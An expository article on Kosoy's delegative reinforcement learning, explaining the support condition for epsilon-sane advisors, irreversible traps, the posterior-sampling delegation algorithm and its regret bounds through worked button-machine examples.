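# When an advisor must sometimes take the best action: the support condition in mentor-guided reinforcement learning

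## Learning when some mistakes cannot be undone

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns what to do by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Most of the field's mathematical guarantees assume that the program can recover from any mistake. One line of work drops this assumption and lets the program pass some of its decisions to an advisor, typically a human, whose choices it watches. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Vanessa Kosoy (2019) proved that such a program can perform far better than its advisor. The proof assumes that the advisor never does irreversible harm. It also assumes the support condition, which is that the advisor has at least a small probability of taking a best action in every situation.

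### Agents, rewards and regret

A simple example is a machine with two buttons, a and b. The machine earns one unit of reward per round while it runs. Pressing a keeps it running, and pressing b breaks it permanently, after which it earns nothing. The agent is the program that presses the buttons. The states are "running" and "broken", and pressing a button is an action. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, possibly at random.

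To compare policies one needs a single number for an endless stream of rewards. The usual device is discounting: a reward n rounds in the future counts γⁿ times its face value, where γ is a number a little below 1. Kosoy also multiplies the sum by 1 − γ, which puts the value of every policy between 0 and 1 when the rewards themselves lie in that range:

value = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The closer γ is to 1, the further ahead the agent plans. Its planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds, which is about 100 rounds at γ = 0.99 and 10,000 at γ = 0.9999. On the machine, always pressing a has value 1. Pressing b in the first round has value 1 − γ, because the machine still runs in that round and the agent earns its reward, but it earns nothing afterwards.

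Regret is the expected value an agent loses relative to some standard. The usual standard is the optimal policy, the one that someone with full knowledge of the environment would follow. An agent that presses b at the start has a regret of γ by this standard.

Any learner will have some regret, since it has to find things out. Theorists ask that regret relative to the optimal policy shrink toward zero as γ approaches 1, so that the loss from learning becomes negligible over a long enough future. Ordinary mistakes are compatible with this requirement. If the agent wastes ten units of reward on working out how something behaves, this adds at most 0.1 to its regret at γ = 0.99 and at most 0.001 at γ = 0.9999. Breaking the machine adds γ, which grows as the horizon lengthens. The "broken" state is therefore a trap, meaning a state from which the agent can never recover the long-term value it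 has lost.

### Two worlds that look alike

A second machine has the buttons swapped, so b keeps it running and a breaks it. Kosoy uses this pair of environments, though not described as machines, to show that no algorithm can learn safely in general.

Before its first press, the agent observes the same things in both worlds, so its first choice cannot depend on which world it is in. Let p be the probability that it presses a first. In the original world, it breaks the machine on its first press with probability 1 − p, so its regret relative to the optimal policy is at least (1 − p)γ. In the twin world, it does so with probability p, so its regret is at least pγ. The two bounds add up to γ, so the agent's regret is at least γ/2 in at least one of the worlds. An agent that chooses its first press by tossing a fair coin loses about half of the attainable value in both worlds, while one that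 always presses a first loses nothing in the original world and nearly everything in the twin.

Better statistics or more computing power would not help, because the observation that would settle the matter comes only after the press, which is too late if the outcome is bad. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it.

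### Resets and repairable errors

Most of the theory avoids the problem of traps through its assumptions or its definition of regret. Some results require that the agent can get from any state to any other. Others divide time into episodes and return the agent to the start after each one. A less obvious approach defines regret by comparing the agent's performance with the best that anyone could do from the states it has already reached. By that measure, an agent that has just broken the machine performs perfectly from then on, because both buttons are now equally useless. Kosoy points out that algorithms that achieve low regret in this sense over broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random.

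Even a small risk per round makes a trap likely over many rounds. If every round brings at least a 0.001 chance of entering a trap, the agent has at most a 37% chance of still being outside it after 1,000 rounds and less than a 1% chance after 5,000. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) make this argument in *REVERSAL-BENCH* and measure the effect in simulation. In one experiment, a robot arm learned to move objects on a table while the researchers moved the target positions progressively closer to the edge. The share of runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 0.10 to 0.95 without resets but stayed at zero with them. The researchers then fixed a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended in a trap, so the failures came from irreversibility and not from the difficulty of the task.

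Some of the falls in these simulations did not result from mistakes. In a companion test, the object was already sliding toward the edge at the start. When the edge was close enough, a controller that could use the simulator to check which states were recoverable still lost the object about 95% of the time, as often as an unprotected controller. Regret relative to the optimal policy does not count these losses, because the optimal policy would lose the object too.

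A simulator is easy to reset because it can save its entire state and restore it. Shaik and Venkataraman acknowledge that real robots cannot do this. One of the methods they tested, which plans with a learned model of its surroundings, eventually found a way past a trap in a navigation task, but it got caught there while it was still exploring. That is tolerable in software. In Kosoy's examples of a spacecraft, surgery and rescue work, even one such mistake may be unacceptable, and a simulation may miss important details of the physical world. Plaut and colleagues similarly note that a car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

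Another approach is to tell the agent in advance which actions are dangerous. Kosoy accepts that some prior knowledge is unavoidable, and considers this a mild requirement for any task people can already perform, since somebody then has the knowledge. But that knowledge is hard to extract. What a surgeon knows about avoiding disaster is complex and partly intuitive, and nobody has a complete formal specification of it. It may be easier to let the agent watch the surgeon operate.

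### Handing the decision to an advisor

In each round of Kosoy's setting, the agent can take an action itself or delegate to the advisor. When it delegates, the advisor chooses an action, which affects the environment exactly as if the agent had taken it. The agent then observes the advisor's choice and the state that follows.

Kosoy credits the arrangement to Jeffery Clouse, who called it "ask for help" in a 1997 technical report with the same title as his 1996 doctoral dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*. In a 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning, García and Fernández describe two rules that Clouse used for deciding when to ask. Under one rule, the learner asked in a fixed percentage of rounds, spread evenly over its training. Under the other, it asked whenever its estimates of the values of all available actions were close together, which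 was taken as a sign of uncertainty. This was a poor measure of uncertainty in mazes, where most moves are about equally good because a wrong turn adds only a few steps. Neither rule specifically looks for traps, whereas Kosoy's agent asks because it cannot yet rule out that the action it would otherwise take is unsafe.

For the two-button machine, one delegation is enough if the agent can rely on its advisor never to break the machine. The agent delegates in the first round, sees the advisor press a, concludes that a is harmless, and presses a itself from then on. In the twin world, it sees the advisor press b and presses b from then on. Its regret relative to the optimal policy is zero in both worlds. Because the agent infers safety from the advisor's choice rather than from what happens afterwards, the inference would hold even if a broken machine took a year to show any symptoms. However,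 it depends on the assumption that the advisor never breaks the machine.

The proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions. It also assumes that the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the advisor chooses actions in it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supported the work and announced the result. Its announcement, *New paper* (2019), acknowledges that the models "still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions". It presents the models as a step toward systems that learn with a human in the loop and come with formal guarantees.

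### Safe actions and best actions

The support condition depends on the difference between a harmless action and an optimal one, which the two-button machine cannot show because its only harmless button is also the optimal one. We therefore add a third button, c, which pauses the machine for one round. A paused machine earns nothing, and it starts again in the next round whatever anyone presses. The table gives the value, in the original world with the machine running, of pressing each button once and acting optimally from then on.

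| Button | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.9999 | Limit as γ → 1 | Safe? | Best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (keep running) | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| c (pause) | 0.9901 | 0.9999 | 1 | yes | no |
| b (break) | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 | no | no |

A safe action loses no long-term value. In Kosoy's formal definition, its value in the limit as γ approaches 1 is as high as that of any other action in the same state. Pausing is safe because it loses only γ(1 − γ), which vanishes as the planning horizon grows. A best action, also known as Blackwell optimal, must be optimal for every γ above some threshold, that is, for every sufficiently long horizon. Pausing is not best, because at any γ below 1 it is slightly worse than pressing a. Every best action is safe, but many safe actions are not best. Both definitions consider only the value still attainable. Once the machine is broken, there is none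 left to lose, so all three buttons count as safe and best.

A difference that vanishes in the limit can still matter, because it can recur in every round. An advisor that presses c whenever the machine is running collects the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, for a value of 1/(1 + γ), or about one half. It never takes an unsafe action, yet it loses about half of what the optimal policy would collect, however long the horizon. Kosoy makes the same point with a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which the agent repeatedly picks among options that yield rewards and no choice has lasting consequences. Every action is safe, so even an advisor that picks at random does no irreversible harm. But if an agent always delegated to that advisor, its regret relative to the optimal policy would never shrink, unless all the options were equally good.

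An advisor may act differently each time it is in the same state, so its policy gives each action a probability in each state. Suppose that when the machine is running, the advisor presses c with probability 0.95, a with probability 0.05, and never presses b. The advisor's support in that state is the set of actions with a probability above zero, however small, which here are a and c.

An advisor like this keeps the machine running only about half the time. An agent that knows the advisor never does anything unsafe can delegate until it sees the advisor press a, then press a itself in every round and earn nearly twice as much as the advisor. If the advisor had always pressed c, the agent would have learned nothing about a and b from its choices. The agent would again be unable to tell the two worlds apart, although it could now pause for ever and settle for half the reward.

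Plain imitation would lead the agent to pause forever. García and Fernández observe that the quality of the teacher's demonstrations heavily limits programs that learn from them, and that a program that explores beyond the demonstrations still faces the problem of what to do in situations they don't cover. Plaut and colleagues aim for their agent to do nearly as well as its advisor, and measure its regret against the advisor's performance. Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy, which is a more ambitious standard whenever the advisor is not optimal.

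An agent that only copies its advisor inherits the advisor's limits. What must the advisor do for the agent to surpass it?

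## What the advisor is required to do

Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if, in every state, it takes only safe actions and takes some best action with a probability above a fixed number ε. Such an advisor may still take safe but suboptimal actions most of the time.

### The definition

Definition 8 of the 2019 paper rests on two functions. V(s, γ) is the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s at discount factor γ. Q(s, a, γ) is the highest value still achievable if the first action is a. If R(s) is the reward in state s and s′ is the state that follows, then

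Q(s, a, γ) = (1 − γ) R(s) + γ E[V(s′, γ)]

where E is the average over the states that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. With finitely many states and actions, Q(s, a, γ) always approaches a limit as γ approaches 1. Kosoy writes this limit as Q⁰(s, a) and defines two sets of actions:

A⁰(s) = the actions with the largest Q⁰(s, a)

A*(s) = the actions with the largest Q(s, a, γ) at every γ above some threshold

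A⁰(s) contains the safe actions, found by taking the limit first and then comparing actions. A*(s) contains the best actions, found by comparing actions at each γ separately.

Every state in a finite environment has a best action. This follows from a classical theorem, restated in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026), that the discount factors from 0 to 1 fall into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy. The best actions are those optimal in the last interval, the one closest to 1.

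Now let υ(a | s) be the probability that the advisor takes action a in state s. The advisor is ε-sane if, for every state s,

1. supp υ(s) ⊆ A⁰(s), and
2. υ(a | s) > ε for some action a in A*(s).

Here supp υ(s) is the advisor's support, and the first line requires it to lie inside the set of safe actions. An advisor that takes an unsafe action even once in a million rounds violates this requirement. The second line, the support condition, applies to a single best action, not to the combined probability of all the best actions. If four actions are tied for best and the advisor takes each with probability 0.01, then ε must be below 0.01, even though the advisor takes a best action 4% of the time.

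### A worked example

Suppose the machine from the previous section no longer restarts by itself after a pause and can also jam. A jammed machine, like a stopped one, earns nothing. The table gives each button's effect, its status, and an invented probability that the advisor presses it.

| State | Button a | Button b | Button c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | keeps it running (best): 0.90 | breaks it (unsafe): 0 | stops it (safe): 0.10 |
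| Stopped | starts it (best): 0.57 | jams it (safe): 0.05 | leaves it stopped (safe): 0.38 |
| Jammed | breaks it (unsafe): 0 | clears the jam and starts it (best): 0.03 | leaves it jammed (safe): 0.97 |

When the machine is jammed, pressing b has value γ and pressing c has value γ², because c delays the restart by a round. Both values approach 1 as γ does, so both buttons are safe, but only b is best. In the fourth state, "broken", all three buttons again count as best. The advisor must press at least one of them with a probability of at least 1/3, so this state puts no tighter limit on ε than the others.

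The advisor presses the best button with probability 0.90 when the machine is running, 0.57 when it is stopped and 0.03 when it is jammed. It is therefore ε-sane for every ε below 0.03 and for no higher value. The average over the three states, 0.50, does not affect this.

Moving the 0.03 in the last row from b to c, so that the advisor always leaves a jammed machine alone, shows why. The average barely changes, from 0.50 to 0.49, but the advisor is no longer ε-sane for any ε. If the machine starts out jammed, an agent with the original advisor could keep delegating until it saw b, which would take 33 rounds on average, and would then know how to clear a jam. With the altered advisor, the agent sees only c, however long it waits, so it cannot distinguish its world from a twin in which a clears the jam and b breaks the machine. By the same argument as for the two-button machine, its regret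 relative to the optimal policy is at least γ/2 in one of the two worlds.

The gap would matter much less if the machine started out running. If an agent delegated until it saw the advisor press *a*, the machine would have less than a 1% chance of jamming first. The definition still covers every state, however unlikely. The condition is sufficient for Kosoy's guarantee, but an agent may do well without it if the agent never needs the advisor's help in the states where the advisor falls short.

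If the advisor instead presses a with probability 0.01 and c with probability 0.96 when the machine is jammed, it violates the other requirement. It still presses the best button often enough, but the agent might now see it press a, conclude that a is safe, and break the machine by pressing it.

### Safe only on average, and only with good play afterwards

If the original advisor acted alone, it would keep the machine running about 70% of the time. The altered advisor would eventually jam the machine and never clear the jam, so it would earn nothing more, even though each of its actions is safe. An action is safe if it preserves the value obtainable by acting optimally from then on, whether or not the advisor would do so.

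The definition also permits gambles. In some state, one action might lead to a long-term value of 0.5 for certain, while another leads to either 1 or 0 with equal probability. If nothing better is available, both actions are safe, because Q⁰ is an average over the possible outcomes. An ε-sane advisor may therefore choose the gamble and lose all long-term value half the time. *Dimensional regret without resets*, an essay from 2018, distinguishes environments where long-term value cannot be lost in expectation from those where it cannot be lost at all. The stricter notion of safety would require more of the advisor.

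The existing notion is very demanding when danger is already present. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) described a closely related requirement as "still unrealistic for humans in the real world" because the advisor must already be able to avoid any catastrophe. Suppose the machine has a leak that brings a 0.001 chance of permanent failure in each round until someone repairs it. Waiting one round loses 0.001 of the long-term value, however long the horizon is. Waiting is therefore unsafe, and an ε-sane advisor must start the repair at once, every time.

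Kosoy wanted guarantees for agents that could avert catastrophes their advisors could not. A follow-up essay from November 2017, *Catastrophe mitigation using DRL* (delegative reinforcement learning), relaxes the requirement in states it classes as dangerous. In those states, the advisor may take an unsafe action with a small probability δ in each round, but it must still have a probability above ε of taking the action that a good policy for removing the danger would take. Once the danger is over, the advisor must again take only safe actions.

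One example in the essay amounts to disarming a bomb with a code of n binary digits. The bomb goes off in each round with a probability of about 1/n⁵. The advisor enters and deletes digits at random. When the right code is complete, the advisor confirms it with probability ε, and it almost never confirms a wrong one. Finding the code this way takes on the order of 2ⁿ rounds, so for large n the bomb almost certainly goes off first. The agent has a fixed list of candidate codes, and it can enter one and let the advisor decide whether to confirm it. The agent's probability of failure falls toward zero as n grows. The agent can therefore succeed with an advisor that recognises the right code but has no realistic chance of finding it.

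### Poor advisors that qualify and good ones that do not

In a multi-armed bandit, where every action is safe, the advisor does not need to know anything. An advisor that picks uniformly at random among the |A| actions takes the best one with probability 1/|A|, so, as Kosoy notes, it meets the condition for any ε below 1/|A|.

If one of ten options always gives a reward of 0.9 and the others give 0.5, the random advisor is ε-sane for every ε below 0.1. An agent that always delegated to it would receive an average reward of 0.54 per round, so its regret relative to the optimal policy would be 0.36 at every discount factor. Kosoy uses this case to show that the theorem is not trivial, since simply obeying an ε-sane advisor does not guarantee low regret. The agent has to learn which of the advisor's choices give high rewards and repeat them.

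A competent advisor can fail the support condition if it does not look far enough ahead. Suppose a machine earns 0.9 per round, and an upgrade would stop it for nine rounds and raise its earnings to 1 per round thereafter. Upgrading is better only if γ⁹ exceeds 0.9, which happens when γ is above about 0.988. An advisor that discounts at 0.98, and so plans about 50 rounds ahead, never upgrades, which is correct for its own discount factor. For longer horizons, upgrading is the best action, and this advisor never takes it. Its actions are all safe, because the loss from postponing the upgrade by a round goes to zero in the limit.

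Kosoy's theorem requires the agent's discount factor to be above the threshold for every environment the agent considers possible. This is hard to check in practice because, as *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) notes, the threshold is generally unknown in reinforcement learning.

An agent with a short-sighted advisor still has some guarantee. An appendix to *Catastrophe mitigation using DRL* replaces the optimal policy with an arbitrary reference policy. The advisor must take the reference policy's action with probability above ε in every state, and none of the advisor's actions may lose long-term value relative to that policy. The agent's regret relative to the reference policy then vanishes as the horizon grows. In the upgrade example, "never upgrade" could serve as the reference policy, and the agent would be guaranteed to approach 0.9, but not 1.

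### The condition must hold in every hypothesis

The agent cannot check whether its advisor is ε-sane by watching it, because the agent does not know which actions are safe. It has to assume from the start that the advisor is ε-sane. In Kosoy's theorem, each hypothesis on the agent's list pairs an environment with an advisor policy. The environments have the same states, actions, starting state and rewards, and differ only in how actions lead from one state to the next. Each advisor policy must be ε-sane for its paired environment, with the same ε for the whole list.

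The two-button machine and its twin are two environments. If the advisor either always presses a or always presses b, there are four possible pairs of environment and advisor. Only the two in which the advisor presses the harmless button are admissible. If the designer also lists the pair in which the advisor presses b on the original machine and breaks it, the agent can no longer conclude that b is harmless when it sees the advisor press b, since the advisor might be careless. This one false hypothesis prevents the inference even if the real advisor is faultless.

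If an action is unsafe in one world and the only best action in another, the advisor must never take it in the first world and must sometimes take it in the second. The advisor can do this only if it knows something about which world it is in, and the agent gains this knowledge by delegating.

The real environment and the real advisor must also appear on the list as a pair, because the theorem covers only the pairs on the list. If the advisor presses b with probability 0.03 but the probability is 0.04 in the closest hypothesis, the real pair is missing and the guarantee does not apply, though the agent may still do well. A worse case is when the advisor does something that every remaining hypothesis rules out. The agent's rule for updating its beliefs then divides by zero, and Kosoy allows the agent to behave arbitrarily from that point on.

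A longer list is more likely to include the truth. Kosoy's 2017 essay extends the result to countably infinite lists, where regret relative to the optimal policy still goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Such a list could include every advisor whose probabilities are rational numbers, if a single ε works for all of them. Plaut and colleagues summarise Kosoy's condition as a nonzero probability of taking the optimal action. This is equivalent in a single finite environment, because the smallest of finitely many positive numbers is positive, but not on an infinite list, where the probabilities could be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with no positive ε below all of them.

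### How the requirement changed between 2017 and 2019

Kosoy originally required much more of the advisor. An earlier essay, from 2017, dealt with delegative inverse reinforcement learning, in which only the advisor sees the rewards, so the agent has little besides the advisor's preferences to guide it. The optimal action had to be the advisor's most likely choice, as part of a stricter condition that tied the probability of each action to its value.

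In October 2017, the "merely sane" essay let the agent see the rewards itself, so Kosoy could drop the requirement that the optimal action be the advisor's most likely one. The advisor now had to avoid unsafe actions and give "some positive probability to a nearly optimal action". The new result covered only finite environments with fully specified states, while the old one had allowed general environments.

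"Nearly optimal" has an exact meaning here. Close to γ = 1, one can expand Q in powers of 1 − γ:

Q(s, a, γ) = Q⁰(s, a) + Q¹(s, a)(1 − γ) + ½ Q²(s, a)(1 − γ)² + …

The safe actions are those with the largest Q⁰. Among these, the actions with the largest Q¹ are nearly optimal and form the set A¹(s). Breaking the remaining ties by Q², Q³ and so on leaves the best actions, A*(s).

An action can be nearly optimal without being best if it earns the same total reward slightly later. Suppose one action gives a unit of reward in the next round and nothing in the round after, a second action gives the same unit one round later, and both then lead back to the same state. Choosing the slower action loses γ(1 − γ)², or about 0.0001 at γ = 0.99. Forgoing the unit altogether loses γ(1 − γ), about a hundred times as much. If the agent chooses the slower action at every opportunity over a horizon of about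 1/(1 − γ) rounds, its losses add up to no more than about 1 − γ, which shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. If it forgoes a unit at every opportunity, it loses a fixed share of the total, as with the advisor that kept pausing the machine.

The distinction corresponds to a standard one between whole policies. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes a series of increasingly strict criteria. The first is the long-run average reward, and the second compares the rewards collected on the way to that average. A policy that meets the second criterion is called "bias optimal", or "nearly Blackwell" in *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*. Taking an action from A¹(s) once and acting optimally afterwards meets this second criterion.

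In February 2018, *More precise regret bound for DRL* changed the requirement from "nearly optimal" to "optimal" by requiring a probability above ε for an action in A*(s). The essay calls this "slightly stronger" than the earlier definition but not substantially different. It adds that the analysis could accommodate the weaker version, but the bound would then have an extra term that depends on the second derivative of V with respect to γ. The 2019 paper kept the stronger version, so an advisor that always takes the slower of the two actions above satisfies the October 2017 definition but not Definition 8.

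## How the agent uses the advisor's choices, and what rarity costs

Kosoy's algorithm relies on the advisor's safety to decide which actions the agent may take by itself, and on the support condition to keep the agent from delegating to the advisor forever. The less often the advisor takes a best action, the more times the agent may need to delegate and the longer the horizon must be before the guarantee is useful.

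### The algorithm

Before its first action, the agent prepares a plan for each of the N hypotheses on its list. The plan contains one action for every state. If the hypothesis is true, that action is best and the advisor takes it with a probability above ε. The support condition guarantees that such an action exists. The agent's belief in a hypothesis is the probability it currently assigns to that hypothesis, starting at 1/N. Kosoy's algorithm then runs as follows.

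1. At the start of every interval of T rounds, the agent draws a hypothesis at random, with its beliefs as the probabilities, and adopts the plan for that hypothesis.
2. In each round, it looks up the plan's action for the current state.
3. It goes through the live hypotheses, meaning those in which its belief is above zero, and checks whether the advisor has a positive probability of taking that action under every one of them.
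4. If so, the agent takes the action itself. If the advisor's probability is zero under even one live hypothesis, the agent delegates.
5. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The evidence is the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's choice.
6. If its belief in a hypothesis has fallen below a threshold η, it sets that belief to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one.

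The agent involves the real advisor only when it delegates in step 4. In step 3, it consults its hypotheses about the advisor, which takes only computing time. If the hypothesis it drew is dropped partway through an interval, then in each remaining round the agent takes any action that passes the check, or delegates if there is none.

The random draw comes from posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, which Osband, Russo and Van Roy applied to reinforcement learning in 2013. An agent that always followed its most probable hypothesis might never try the plan that suits a less probable but true one. With random draws, the agent follows each hypothesis for a share of the intervals that matches its belief in that hypothesis. It keeps the same plan for T rounds to give the plan time to work, and nothing resets when an interval ends.

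The algorithm in the October 2017 essay had the same main parts, but Kosoy had the agent discard a sampled hypothesis as soon as the delegation routine rejected its recommendation. The 2019 algorithm keeps the hypothesis at that point and uses the evidence to determine whether to discard it later.

### A run on the pausing machine

In the earlier example of the machine with a pause button, while the machine is running, the advisor presses c, the pause button, with probability 0.95 and the button that keeps it running with probability 0.05. The agent has two hypotheses. The button that keeps the machine running is a under the original wiring and b under the twin wiring. When the machine is paused, the advisor presses c under both hypotheses.

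Suppose the original wiring is the real one and the agent draws the twin. It plans to press b, but the advisor never presses b under the original hypothesis, so the agent delegates. The advisor probably presses c, which has the same probability under both hypotheses, so the agent's beliefs stay at one half each. The machine is now paused, and the agent can press c without asking, because the advisor might do so under either hypothesis. The machine restarts and the agent has to delegate again. Drawing the original hypothesis would not have helped, because the agent would have planned to press a, which the advisor never does under the twin hypothesis.

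This goes on until the advisor presses a, which takes 20 delegations on average. That press is impossible under the twin hypothesis, so the agent's belief in the twin falls to zero. If the agent drew the twin for the current interval, it may still waste a few rounds on pauses before the interval ends. From the next interval on, it presses a every time and never delegates again.

### Why "the advisor might do this" is enough

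If the true hypothesis is live, any action that passes the check in step 3 is safe. The real advisor has a positive probability of taking that action in the current state, and an ε-sane advisor has zero probability of taking an unsafe action. This holds whether the advisor takes the action nine times in ten or once in a million rounds. The argument depends only on whether the probability is above zero, which is why the definition does not allow even a tiny probability of an unsafe action.

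The agent does not need to have seen the advisor take the action in the same state, or at all. Suppose it looks after ten machines with the same unknown wiring, and attending to each one is a separate state. Seeing the advisor press a on one running machine rules out the twin wiring for all ten, so the agent can operate the other nine without asking. An agent that copied only what it had seen would have to wait for a demonstration on each machine. Accordingly, Kosoy's bounds contain the number of hypotheses but not the number of states.

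The check is also strict, because a single live hypothesis can block an action, however improbable that hypothesis is. Evidence makes many false hypotheses less and less probable without ever ruling them out, so an agent that waited for certainty might delegate forever. Kosoy introduces the threshold η so that the agent can take "calculated risks", acting despite a small remaining probability that the action is unsafe.

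The agent will sometimes drop the true hypothesis. The certificate is then void, and the agent may enter a trap. Each time the agent drops a hypothesis, the probability that it is the true one is at most η. The agent can drop at most N − 1 hypotheses before it runs out of false ones, so the probability that it ever drops the true one is at most η(N − 1). With ten hypotheses and η = 0.001, this is less than 1%.

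### What the agent learns from a delegation

Kosoy bounds the number of delegations using entropy, which measures the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain of one hypothesis and largest when it considers them all equally likely. For N equally likely hypotheses, it equals ln N, the natural logarithm of N, which is about 0.7 for two hypotheses, 2.3 for ten and 6.9 for a thousand. New evidence lowers entropy on average, and the expected reduction is the information the evidence carries. If every delegation carries at least a certain amount of information, the agent can make only a limited number before it has nothing left to learn.

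An agent following the algorithm delegates only when its live hypotheses disagree about the advisor. Usually, it delegates because the plan's action fails the check. In that case, the agent assigns probability at least η to the hypothesis it sampled, under which the advisor takes the action with probability above ε, and at least η to a rival hypothesis under which the advisor never takes it. If the advisor takes the action, the rival is refuted; otherwise, the sampled hypothesis becomes slightly less probable.

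The agent may also delegate when the hypothesis it drew is no longer live and no action passes the check. Each action is then impossible for the advisor under at least one live hypothesis, so any action the advisor takes refutes at least one of them.

To put a number on the information, Kosoy considers the agent's own forecast of how likely the advisor is to take the plan's action, averaged over the live hypotheses. If this forecast is above roughly 0.37ε, learning that the rival hypothesis was true would bring it down to zero. If the forecast is lower, learning that the sampled hypothesis was true would raise it above ε. At least one of these changes is large, and the agent's belief in the hypothesis that would cause it is at least η. For any ε below 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, Kosoy concludes that

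information per delegation ≥ η ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1))

For small ε, the right-hand side is close to ηε/2.7. Dividing the starting entropy by this amount gives

expected number of delegations ≤ ln N / [η ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1))] ≈ 2.7 ln N / (ηε)

Strictly speaking, this holds for an imaginary agent that receives a signal revealing the true hypothesis whenever its belief in that hypothesis falls below η. The signal makes dropping improbable hypotheses a valid Bayesian inference, because if no signal arrives, any hypothesis with probability below η must be false. Low probability alone would not justify dropping them. The real agent behaves the same way unless it drops the true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most η(N − 1).

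For the pausing machine, we can calculate the average number of delegations exactly. Each delegation has a 0.05 probability of identifying the true hypothesis, which removes all the remaining entropy, and otherwise it removes none. The expected information per delegation is therefore 0.05 × ln 2, and dividing the initial entropy of ln 2 by this gives the correct average, 20. The general formula gives about 74, even with η at 1/2, the highest value that keeps both hypotheses under consideration at the start. With ten hypotheses and η = 0.001, it gives about 123,000 delegations for ε = 0.05 and about 63 million for ε = 0.0001.

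Rarity slows learning just as much when the only evidence is that the advisor never takes an action. Suppose the advisor always presses c, but the agent also considers a hypothesis under which the advisor presses a with probability 0.05 and otherwise presses c. Each press of c multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by 0.95. If the agent starts by giving the two hypotheses equal probability and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below 0.01, it needs 90 delegations to drop this one. If the probability of a is 0.0001 instead, it needs about 46,000.

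### Where the argument fails without the support condition

The agent learns something from a blocked action because the advisor might take that action under the hypothesis the agent drew. This step is why ε must be above zero.

Suppose the advisor on the pausing machine always presses c, under both the original and the twin hypothesis. If the agent draws the original, the best action is a, but the advisor never takes it, so a fails the check and the agent delegates. The advisor then presses c. Both hypotheses predicted this with certainty, so the agent's beliefs don't change. If the agent draws the twin, the same thing happens with b. The agent therefore delegates whenever the machine is running and never learns anything, so it never does better than the advisor.

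In the formula, the information per delegation becomes η ln 1, which is zero, and the limit on the number of delegations becomes infinite. A longer horizon or a different η would not help. The agent might still escape if the hypotheses differed in some other way, for example in the advisor's safe choices, but the assumptions would not guarantee it.

### Theorem 1

Delegations are only one source of loss. The agent can also lose reward by following plans made for false hypotheses, or by dropping the true one. Theorem 1 in Kosoy's paper puts these losses together. If each of the N hypotheses takes its turn as the truth, the agent's average regret relative to the optimal policy is at most

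C × [ηN + t̄/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + ((1 − γ)T ln N / η²)(1/ε + |A|)]

C is a constant that does not depend on the problem, and the paper does not give its value. The quantity t̄ is roughly the number of rounds of reward that a recoverable mistake can lose, because such a mistake loses at most about (1 − γ)t̄ of the total value. Formally, t̄ is the average, over the hypotheses, of the steepest rate at which any state's optimal value changes with the discount factor between the agent's γ and 1. For the pausing machine, t̄ is 1.

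| Term | What the agent loses |
|---|---|
| ηN | It may drop the true hypothesis, after which it has no protection against traps. |
| t̄/T | At the end of an interval, it may be in a worse state than the optimal policy would have reached, though not in a trap. |
| √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) | While it is still learning, it follows plans made for false hypotheses. |
| ((1 − γ)T ln N / η²)(1/ε + \|A\|) | When it delegates, the advisor may take safe but wasteful actions. |

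The square root comes from a second information argument, similar to one that Russo and Van Roy used in 2016 to analyse ordinary Thompson sampling. If following the sampled plans earns less than following the true one would, the rewards themselves help distinguish the hypotheses. An average shortfall of x in an interval yields at least 2ηx² of information. Since only ln N is available in total, large shortfalls cannot last long.

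Only the delegation term contains ε. Kosoy counts each delegation as if it lost all the value of an interval, about (1 − γ)T of the total. Multiplying this by the number of delegations, which is of order ln N/(ηε), gives the term except for a second factor of 1/η. That factor arises because the proof compares the agent with one that has drawn the true hypothesis, and the agent's chance of drawing it may be as low as η.

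The sum 1/ε + |A| replaces 1/ε because the information argument requires ε to be below 1/|A|. An advisor that takes the best action more often than that also satisfies the condition for smaller values of ε, so the proof uses one of those. As a result, a more expert advisor improves the bound only modestly. With ten actions, the sum is 20 for an advisor with ε = 0.1 and just over 11 for one that nearly always takes the best action.

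The theorem also limits how often the agent asks. Averaged over the hypotheses in the same way, the probability of more than K delegations is at most

C × [ηN + (ln N / (Kη))(1/ε + |A|)]

Raising K shrinks the last term but leaves ηN, because an agent that has dropped the truth may go on asking indefinitely.

### Corollary 1

The designer chooses η and T, and both choices involve a compromise. A small η protects the true hypothesis but lets false ones block actions for longer. A large T reduces the losses from changing plans but makes each delegation more expensive in Kosoy's accounting. Corollary 1 uses

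η = [(1 − γ)(ln N)(1/ε + |A|)(t̄ + 1) / N²]^(1/4)

and makes T proportional to (1 − γ)^(−1/4) and to (1/ε + |A|)^(−1/4). With these values, the terms for dropping the truth, changing plans and delegating are all of about the same size, and the square-root term is smaller.

The result holds for each hypothesis separately and not only on average, which costs another factor of N. Whichever hypothesis is true, the agent's regret relative to the optimal policy is at most CΞ(1 − γ)^(1/4), where

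Ξ = [N⁶ (ln N)(1/ε + |A|)(t̄ + 1)]^(1/4)

The probability of more than K delegations is at most

C × [Ξ(1 − γ)^(1/4) + (1/K)(N⁶ (ln N)³ (1/ε + |A|)³ / (1 − γ))^(1/4)]

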